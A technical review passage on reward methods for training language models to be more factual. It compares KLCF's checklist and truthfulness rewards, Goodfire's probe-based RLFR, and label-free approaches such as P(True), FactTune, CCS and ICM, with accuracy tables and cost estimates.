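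For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce an answer that the policy never writes. But a reward that uses this knowledge could still penalise the wrong answers and so teach the policy to abstain.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone's spouse is, while P(True) used no labels. Part of the gap may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations.

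### How KLCF prepares its labels

Li and colleagues at Baidu based their method, the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework (KLCF), on the idea that training elicits existing knowledge. It is meant to make the policy state more of what the base model knows and less of what it doesn't. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so the researchers approximate it with the claims that the base model makes when asked and that Wikipedia supports. They collect these claims once, before reinforcement learning, from the base model's eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions. The prompt includes a few worked examples, and a high sampling temperature makes the answers vary. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model extracts the claims, and a 72-billion-parameter model checks them against Wikipedia and labels each one "support", "refute" or "not enough info". The researchers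 then remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist.

This produced an average of 38 supported claims per question for the 14B version of Qwen2.5, which the filter cut to a checklist of 11. Li and colleagues repeated the process for the 7B and 32B versions.

Eight answers show only part of what a model knows. If the base model states a fact in 30% of its answers, the chance that the fact appears at least once in eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. If it states the fact in 1% of its answers, the chance is about 8%. The checklist therefore misses most of the facts that the model rarely states. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, the questions the model rarely answered correctly were the most useful ones. Those experiments used short answers, so the loss may be smaller for long answers, which have room for many facts.

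### The KLCF reward

During reinforcement learning, another fine-tuned model compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The truthfulness reward model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, separately gives every claim in the answer a score s between 0 and 1. These judgements produce three rewards:

- Recall reward = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradictory + missing)
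- Precision reward = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradictory)
- Truthfulness reward = average of s over all claims in the answer

The precision reward covers only the subjects on the checklist, so it is narrower than factual precision. The full reward is

R = κ·R_recall + γ·R_precision + μ·R_truth + 0.1·R_quality + R_length + R_format,

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. In the main version, κ and γ are each 1/4 and μ is 1/2. R_quality comes from a general reward model trained on human preferences. R_length is 0 for answers of up to 850 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and falls steadily to −1 at 2,048. R_format is −1 if the output lacks the required structure and 0 otherwise.

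Suppose a checklist has 10 items, and an answer is consistent with 6, contradicts 2 and omits 2. The recall reward is 0.6 and the precision reward is 0.75. If the answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.8, the factual part of the reward is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.74.

Adding one of the missing facts, with a truthfulness score of 0.9, raises this to about 0.77. Adding an invented detail that scores 0.1 lowers it to about 0.72.

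A claim outside the checklist affects only the truthfulness reward, and it raises that reward only if it scores above the answer's current average. A reward for precision alone creates the same incentive towards short answers. The recall reward counters this incentive, but only for facts that the base model stated during preparation and that Wikipedia confirmed. The policy earns little or nothing for including a true but rarely stated fact, and may lose a little if the reward model has low confidence in it.

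### How much the labels add

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each truthfulness reward model from the same base model as the policy. They tested each reward model on 3,000 claims, half supported and half refuted, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared the results with the base model's own judgement, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Model size | Base model, no examples | Base model, a few examples | Fine-tuned reward model |
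|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| 32B | 77.8% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

Fine-tuning on a very large set of labelled claims added less than 4 percentage points to what a few examples achieved, and only 1.3 points for the largest model. This fits the idea that the base model already contains the signal and that labels mainly teach the model to report it. It also means the Wikipedia checks did little to correct the base model's beliefs in general, because a reward model that had learned many new facts from its labels should have improved more over a few examples.

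An accuracy of 83% on a balanced test also means something different during training, where false claims are much rarer. Among the 14B model's claims that received a clear verdict, Wikipedia refuted about 5%. Suppose the reward model judges 1,000 such claims, 50 of them false, and makes mistakes equally often on true and false ones. It would mark about 42 of the false claims as false, but also about 157 of the true ones, so nearly four in five of the claims it rejected would be true. Because the reward averages the scores of all the claims in an answer, random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of claim do not.

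Claims without a clear verdict are a further difficulty. Of roughly 690,000 claims from the 14B model, the verifier labelled about 80% as supported, under 4% as refuted and nearly 17% as "not enough info". Li and colleagues left the "not enough info" claims out of the reward model's training data. These probably include many true details that Wikipedia doesn't mention, but an invented detail about an obscure person would often get the same label. The reward model therefore has to generalise from errors that Wikipedia contradicts to inventions that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

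Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that using this knowledge as a boundary could reinforce the model's mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia labels to reduce this risk, and describe what remains as a trade-off between honesty and correctness. The policy learns to express the base model's knowledge, which is useful to the extent that it is accurate. In their experiments, it was useful enough that the trained models improved on several benchmarks that check claims against outside sources.

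### Reading the reward from activations

KLCF's reward model is a full language model that reads and judges each claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) instead uses probes. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), trains Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw its own false claims. The probes compute the reward from the activations of the model as it was before this training.

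The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. Gemma wrote four detailed answers to each of about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims and checked each one twice, and a verdict counted only if both checks agreed. Gemini found that 65% of the claims were supported and 23% were not, with the rest unclear.

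Prasad and colleagues then presented each unsupported claim to Gemma as a possible mistake by a "student", and asked it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemini graded the results, again using web search. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding another, but 69.4% of the retractions properly withdrew the faulty claim. We would expect this gap if Gemma often lacks the right fact, since it can retract a claim without knowing what should replace it.

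Four probes were trained on these labels. The table gives each probe's AUC on held-out data. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | 0.94 |
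| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right part of a false claim | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error and adds no new one | 0.88 |

The localisation and classification probes find likely hallucinations, and the other two provide the reward. The probes are less reliable in use than these figures suggest, because the classification probe relies on the claim boundaries that the localisation probe finds. On text from the trained policy, 85% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations, but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

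In each round of training, the policy answers a set of prompts and the probes flag suspicious claims. The policy then writes 32 different responses to each flagged claim, and training compares their rewards within the group, as in GRPO. A copy of the original Gemma first checks whether each response is readable and specific. The reward then follows these rules:

- An unreadable or badly formatted response earns −0.2.
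- A vague response, or one that doesn't carry out the correction or retraction it was meant to make, earns 0.
- Any other correction earns the correction probe's estimate of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The upper limit drops to 0.65 if the correction is not specific enough to replace the original claim.
- Any other retraction earns the retraction probe's estimate, limited to the same range of 0.1 to 0.95 and then multiplied by 0.65.

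A retraction can therefore earn at most about 0.62, so a specific correction is better whenever the correction probe scores it higher. This resembles the reward for abstaining in earlier methods, because the policy has a reason to replace a claim when it knows the right fact and to withdraw it otherwise. Retractions are easier to learn, so an adjustable penalty on them pushes the policy towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

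The probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing the activations directly. Prasad and colleagues estimate that each reward costs about one-ninetieth as much as a check by Gemini.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. This figure describes the whole system, including the probes that monitor the policy as it writes. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 possible responses, the reward probes help choose one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the policy continues. The reduction has three parts, which the paper's detailed results, averaged over three runs, allow one to express as hallucinations per answer:

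| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| After also counting the errors that these resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained policy alone accounts for 10 percentage points. The reward scored only the policy's responses to flagged claims, never its original answers, so this improvement is a side effect of learning to fix mistakes. Answers contained about 63 claims both before and after training, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. A separate comparison by Gemini showed no clear preference between the two models' answers.

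The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows. Once an answer contains a correction, the policy doesn't build on the original error, and it also seems to become more careful in general. Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports in its summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, that inserting the untrained Gemma's own corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%. When the errors those corrections resolved are also counted, the untrained model and the probes together reduced hallucinations by about 31%, more than half the headline figure.

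Direct fixes contribute the remaining 13 points. The policy resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer, but it also challenged about 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. In the final system, it almost never maintained a flagged claim that was true, whereas the untrained model did so roughly 30% to 40% of the time. The policy probably learned to treat flagged claims as false because only corrections and retractions can earn a positive score.

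Even with monitoring, the policy mishandled 42% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. It fixed 22% and properly retracted 36%. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction near the start disrupted the rest. In one answer about a United States Supreme Court case, the policy began well, then wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

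Gemini used the same prompts and tools to label the training data and to grade the final answers, so the policy may have learned some of Gemini's errors. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. Someone who wants to run a more factual model without probes should expect roughly the 10% reduction, not the 58%.

### Why probes might do better than written judgements

One experiment tested whether the activations contained information that Gemma could not put into words. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the researchers chose among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. Picking a response at random resolved about 17% of the hallucinations, choosing with Gemma's ratings resolved 21.8%, and choosing with the probes resolved 34.5%. Prasad and colleagues describe the probes' advantage as nearly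 15 percentage points, though the gap in their full results table is just under 13.

Goodfire interprets the gap as evidence that Gemma represents which responses are better but cannot identify them when asked. It suggests several reasons why a model might fail to use the information in its activations. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, since it also learned to write fiction. Ordinary training may have rewarded confident and fluent answers over accurate ones. The parts of the network that check facts may also have little influence on the parts that produce text.

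The probes' advantage may also come from their training labels. The correction probe learned from about 490,000 graded examples and the retraction probe from about 138,000, while Gemma rated responses without any such training. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma on the same labels to give written ratings. KLCF's reward model is similar to this for single claims, and there the labels added only a few points to a well-prompted base model. If the same held for Gemma, most of the probes' advantage would come from the activations. But judging a correction is harder than judging a claim, and the models differ, so the comparison between the two papers is only suggestive.

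Prasad and colleagues also used their labels for imitation, by fine-tuning Gemma on the correction data. This raised its rate of successful corrections by only about 2% to 4%, a gain that reinforcement learning achieved easily. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's written ratings as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to the ratings, which did not separate good responses from bad ones well. They did not repeat the experiment with the final method because it was too expensive.

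## The case for training without correctness labels

Labels made KLCF's reward models only about 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than a base model given a few examples. If pretraining has already taught a model to tell true statements from false ones, developers may be able to skip the labels and take the reward from the model itself.

Besides saving effort, training without correctness labels could avoid some limits of human supervision. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people can reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained on people's ratings can learn to make errors the raters don't notice. Specialists can't label an answer if they can't tell whether it is right, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to settle the matter. A model trained on far more text than any specialist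 has read might still represent the right answer.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest signal of this kind, P(True), on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except for overconfidence at the extremes.

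The models had more trouble judging their own answers, which tend to look plausible to them. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Those examples include the correct verdicts, so the well-calibrated version of P(True) uses a few labels.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly with short answers. In almost all tests, larger models were better at judging their own answers, and this ability improved faster with size than the ability to answer. Label-free rewards may therefore work better on large models than on the 7-billion-parameter models used in the first training experiments.

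### Turning confidence into a training signal

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used a model's confidence to train it on long answers. Their method is called FactTune, and its reference-free version works as follows:

1. The model writes 10 biographies of each person, or 6 answers to each medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and turns each one into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
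3. Llama 1 7B answers each question 20 times. The claim's score is the share of these answers that fall into the largest group of matching ones.
4. Each biography or medical answer gets the average score of its claims. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair.

The score in step 3 measures how consistently the model answers the question, whether or not the original claim matches the most common answer. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95. The method therefore mainly teaches the model to write about subjects on which it gives consistent answers.

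In the reference-based version, a fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia, as in FActScore. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for both versions on Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Biographies: % correct | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong | Medical: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5 |
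| FactTune, model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3 |

Training on confidence alone produced about three-quarters of the Wikipedia version's gain in precision on biographies and just under half of it on medical questions. These gains came from removing wrong claims, while the Wikipedia version also added correct ones. With Llama 1, the medical gain from confidence was only about 1 point, and the number of wrong claims rose slightly.

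Tian and colleagues also used FActScore to grade the results, which favours the version trained on its labels. But human raters confirmed a large improvement for that version on Llama 1, with the share of correct claims in biographies rising from 58.2% to 84.6%. They did not rate the confidence version.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, used P(True) instead of repeated answers. The model estimates the probability that each claim in its own answer is true, the average becomes the answer's score, and DPO trains the model on the resulting preferences. This score depends on what each claim says, so a model that has learned that Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist can give a low probability to the claim that he is a flautist.

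The model turned out to be overconfident in its own claims. To correct this, they added a step called Self-Knowledge Tuning (SK-Tuning). They sampled the model's answers to about 82,000 questions, compared them with reference answers, and trained the model to give the right verdict on each. This version therefore uses correctness labels once, although the paper describes the framework as needing no external knowledge. The results for Llama 2 7B show how much the labels mattered:

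| Training | TruthfulQA, correct option chosen (%) | TruthfulQA, written answers rated true (%) | Biographies, FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.9 | 50.4 | 40.5 |
| P(True) without labels | 43.2 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| P(True) after SK-Tuning | 44.1 | 55.1 | 46.5 |

Without labels, the gain on biographies was about 2 points, and written answers to TruthfulQA became less truthful. This may be because the untuned P(True) is an unreliable signal for some kinds of questions. In a separate test, its AUC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.80 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but 0.51, about the same as guessing, on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. It is unclear why multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose so much with such a weak signal.

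Other methods use the model's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Intuitor. At each token, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform. The average over the output, called "self-certainty", replaces the correctness reward in GRPO.

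Intuitor raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO reached 63.6% whether it used reference answers or treated the model's most frequent answer as correct.

These results may not carry over to factual questions. Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on MMLU-Pro, which includes many questions on subjects such as history and law, and its accuracy barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.9%. GRPO with reference answers raised it to 40.3%. The training used only mathematics problems, so this is weak evidence about how a confidence reward would work on factual questions. In mathematics, working through a problem more carefully can often make a model both more confident and more likely to be right. There is much less to work through when recalling a birth date. Training with a confidence reward can also collapse if it runs for a long time.

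### Searching for labels that fit together

The methods so far score each claim or answer separately. Another approach uses the logical relations between statements. Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives the two versions scores of p₁ and p₂, training minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

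The first term is smallest when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term discourages the probe from giving both versions 0.5. Across six models and ten question sets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, at Anthropic and other institutions, developed a more demanding test of whether labels fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled statements and a pretrained model. It searches for the set of True and False labels D with the highest score

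U(D) = α·M(D) − C(D).

Mutual predictability, M(D), is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each statement's assigned label after reading all the other labelled statements. It is high when the labels appear to follow a single rule that the model can recognise. C(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled True. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

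They illustrate the score with four statements about which actions are more harmless. The following example has the same structure, but uses facts and invented probabilities:

1. Ankara is the capital of Turkey.
2. Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.
3. Ottawa is the capital of Canada.
4. Toronto is the capital of Canada.

Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can statements 3 and 4. For simplicity, suppose the model gives all four labels in a set the same probability. With α = 50, the scores are:

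| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α·M(D) | C(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row, which is correct, scores much higher than the third, where the labels follow no common rule. The second row is wrong about every capital but still scores fairly well, because its labels consistently treat the largest city in each country, Istanbul or Toronto, as the capital.

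The last row has the highest score of all. Calling everything true makes the labels very easy to predict, and the penalty for two contradictory pairs, each counted once in each order, is only 4. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Label a few statements at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
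2. Pick another statement, strongly favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to a labelled one. The search can also return to a labelled statement.
3. Show the model the other labelled statements, and choose the label that it finds most likely.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the permitted combinations of labels for the two statements and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D) by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
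6. Repeat from step 2.

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 drops from 61% at the start to about 2% by the thousandth step. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### How well the labels work

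Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM found, then tested the models on judging TruthfulQA answers, judging solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies from Alpaca, a set of assistant conversations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference labels (one person's choices for Alpaca) | 92.0 | 78.1 | 65.5 |
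| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| CCS probe | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

On TruthfulQA, ICM came within about 1 point of training on the true labels and was 28 points ahead of CCS. The researchers initially thought this was too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on another model. They could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, so they couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions. They argue this is unlikely to explain the result, because without ICM the base model judged only about 60% of the answers correctly.

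The TruthfulQA result comes from a model with 70 billion parameters. ICM did moderately worse than the true labels on a model with 8 billion. The 90.9% figure measures how well the model judges proposed answers, and Wen and colleagues did not use this judge to train a policy for factuality.

They also tried a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time, close to the 80.5% achieved with true labels. This supports the idea that a model can supply better labels than people can. However, the researchers could check these answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, and they could not do the same for a question that nobody can answer.

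ICM's mistakes also appear to differ from random noise. When Wen and colleagues randomly changed true labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the altered labels worked less well as prompt examples than ICM's did. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably fit that understanding too, and training on them could reinforce the model's misconceptions.

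### An assistant trained on an unsupervised reward model

Wen and colleagues next used ICM to train a reward model for a general assistant. They took 5,000 pairs of outputs and used a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label which output in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. Because the outputs were too long to all fit into one prompt, they used a variant of ICM that divides the data into parts. It trains a model on all the parts but one, uses that model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. Where labels contradict each other, the variant uses the most confident one.

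Researchers trained one assistant with an unsupervised reward model and another with a reward model based on high-quality human labels, using 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning for each. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants. Their average scores were about equal, but the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

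The lower scores are a reason for caution in factuality training, because factual questions, like mathematics and code, have definite right answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that human labels are especially good on such tasks. When they tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was also more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult sets, one of them mathematical, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

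Results with a weaker model were more favourable to ICM. According to Anthropic's summary of an earlier version of the work, an unsupervised reward model and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku each beat their human-supervised counterparts. If the argument for label-free training is right, the advantage of such training should grow as models become more capable. In these experiments it shrank, possibly because people could still label the tasks well.

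Later work also casts doubt on how much ICM's elaborate search contributes. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for its success. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a reader who was replicating the method reported finding that consistency played a much larger part. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM with simpler procedures. One of these, bootstrapping, puts the model's own predictions into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. It produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

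### Consistent labels for the wrong concept

ICM finds labels that the model considers coherent, but these may not be the labels the developer wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and treated that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only find concepts that are "salient" to the model, meaning ones it readily applies to the task.

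Truth is a natural concept, but other concepts can be more salient. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that CCS has no built-in preference for truth. Suppose a property divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains an even number of words, and the probe gives "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other. The two scores always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the CCS formula are zero, the best possible result, even though the probe has learned nothing about truth.

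The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether CCS probes could learn to tell if film reviews were positive. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, many probes learned to detect the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of judging the review.

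Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It does rule out labels that follow no recognisable rule, which CCS permits. But if every label matched Alice's opinion, a model could also easily predict each label from the others, and the same is true of the labels for the largest cities in the example above. ICM therefore still depends on truth being a more natural rule for the model than the alternatives.

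The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and related methods as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent, and proves that they succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. That condition is doubtful for subjects on which much of the pretraining text repeats the same mistake. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong.

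*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on data with misleading features, using bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of ICM. In one experiment, models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem after reading that a professor agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the most salient features reduce accuracy the most.

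Another experiment, closer to factuality training, used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. A reward based on labels like these would train a policy to favour one side's claims.

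In the same study, CCS did much worse when all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct. Like some other methods, CCS assumes that the training data contain similar numbers of true and false statements. Claims from real models are also one-sided, since Wikipedia refuted fewer than 4% of the claims that Li and colleagues collected for KLCF. The methods in the study were also overconfident about political value judgements that have no correct answer, so a reward based on these methods could encourage a policy to take firm positions where it should abstain.

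Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the predictions of many probes, and the other added labelled examples from the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

Most of the misleading features came from tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might represent truth more strongly. But a developer would need correct answers to find out. People can discover that a method has learned political leaning or a professor's opinion by checking a sample of the labels. Label-free training would be most useful where nobody can do this check, but the reward could then be wrong without anyone noticing.

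## How much cost is saved and which claims become scorable

The main practical reason to score answers without evidence is to save compute. Li and colleagues give the most detailed timings. They compare KLCF with the same training loop using FActScore as the reward, both on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Part of a training step | KLCF (seconds) | FActScore (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 35 | 35 |
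| Computing the rewards | 127 | 1,056 |
| Updating the policy and other work | 50 | 50 |
| Whole step | 212 | 1,141 |

Reward computation is 8.3 times faster with KLCF, but the whole step is only 5.4 times faster because the other parts take as long as before. The paper's main text mistakenly gives 5.4 as the reduction in reward time. Even with KLCF, computing rewards takes 60% of the time in each step.

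### When the preparation pays for itself

KLCF also needs about 20 hours of preparation on four H100s. Each training step then saves 1,056 − 127 = 929 seconds. Twenty hours is 72,000 seconds, so the number of steps that recovers the preparation time is

72,000 ÷ 929 ≈ 78.

Li and colleagues calculate that using KLCF instead of FActScore saves 25.8 hours in a run of 100 steps, or 5.8 hours after subtracting preparation time. But they go through roughly 13,200 questions twice, 64 at a time, which implies a run of about 410 steps. A single run of that length takes about 44 hours with KLCF, including preparation, and about 130 hours with FActScore, so KLCF is about three times as fast.

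These figures measure elapsed time and don't account for the difference in hardware. Preparation uses 80 GPU-hours, and each step saves about 4.1 GPU-hours if all 16 GPUs stay reserved while the rewards are pending. Measured in GPU-hours, KLCF's savings offset its preparation after about 20 steps.

Li and colleagues say the results of the preparation can be reused for any number of training runs and for other model sizes. Reuse across runs from the same base model is plausible and would increase the saving. Reuse across sizes is more doubtful, since they prepared separate checklists and reward models for each size they trained.

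### Searches and tokens per answer

In a separate test, Li and colleagues scored the same 50 answers with each method, using 14-billion-parameter models and two H100s. The table gives averages per answer. The search and token counts come from the parallel test.

| Reward | Seconds, one request at a time | Seconds, requests in parallel | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
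| FActScore | 198.1 | 10.6 | 52 | 56,678 | 5,926 |
| VeriScore | 234.5 | 10.9 | 33 | 334,078 | 3,407 |
| KLCF | 57.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1,453 | 851 |

Running requests in parallel made VeriScore about 21 times faster, a larger gain than switching from VeriScore to KLCF.

With 64 questions per training step and eight answers to each, the policy writes 512 answers per step. At 52 searches per answer, FActScore would make about 26,600 searches per step. After 26 steps, it would have checked about 690,000 claims, as many as KLCF's entire preparation for the 14B model covered.

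### What probes save in dollars

Prasad and colleagues estimate the cost of scoring the about 9.8 million responses used in 300 steps of RLFR. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Grading the responses with Gemini would cost $344,064, assuming one web search per response at $35 per 1,000 searches.

The $3,818 does not include the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of 10, and graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions, for a total of roughly 1.65 million requests. If each request used one search at the same price, the search fees would be about $58,000. The probes would then cost about $62,000 in total, so for a single run they would be five to six times cheaper than Gemini, instead of 90 times. The savings would cover the cost of the labels after about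 51 steps.

The Gemini estimate also covers only search fees, so it leaves out the cost of running Gemini on 9.8 million responses. But it assumes a new search for every response, although training compares 32 responses to the same flagged claim. If each group shared one search, the fees would fall to about $10,800, less than the estimated search fees for the labels. The true figure would be higher, because corrections that introduce new facts would need further searches. The probes are probably still cheaper, but how much they save depends heavily on how efficiently the verifier searches.

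### Whether faster verifiers narrow the gap

Verifiers have become faster since VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a version that gathers evidence for whole sentences and uses one fine-tuned model to extract and judge the claims. It reports a 6.6-fold speedup and 39% lower search costs, but its average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for the new version, imply a speedup of about 4.5-fold. Binary RAR is two to four times faster than VeriScore.

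FActScore and VeriScore took almost the same time in Li and colleagues' parallel test, so the table below applies speedups of this size to FActScore's 1,056 seconds per step.

| Verifier speedup | Reward time per step (seconds) | Steps to recover KLCF's preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,056 | 78 |
| 2 times | 528 | 180 |
| 4 times | 264 | 526 |
| 6.6 times | 160 | about 2,200 |

If the verifier were four times faster, one full run would no longer save enough time to make up for the preparation. This calculation is rough, because a speedup over the original VeriScore may shrink when training already runs requests in parallel. Extra hardware can also make a verifier faster. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 32 GPUs for their fast VeriScore, in addition to the 40 that trained the policy and generated its answers.

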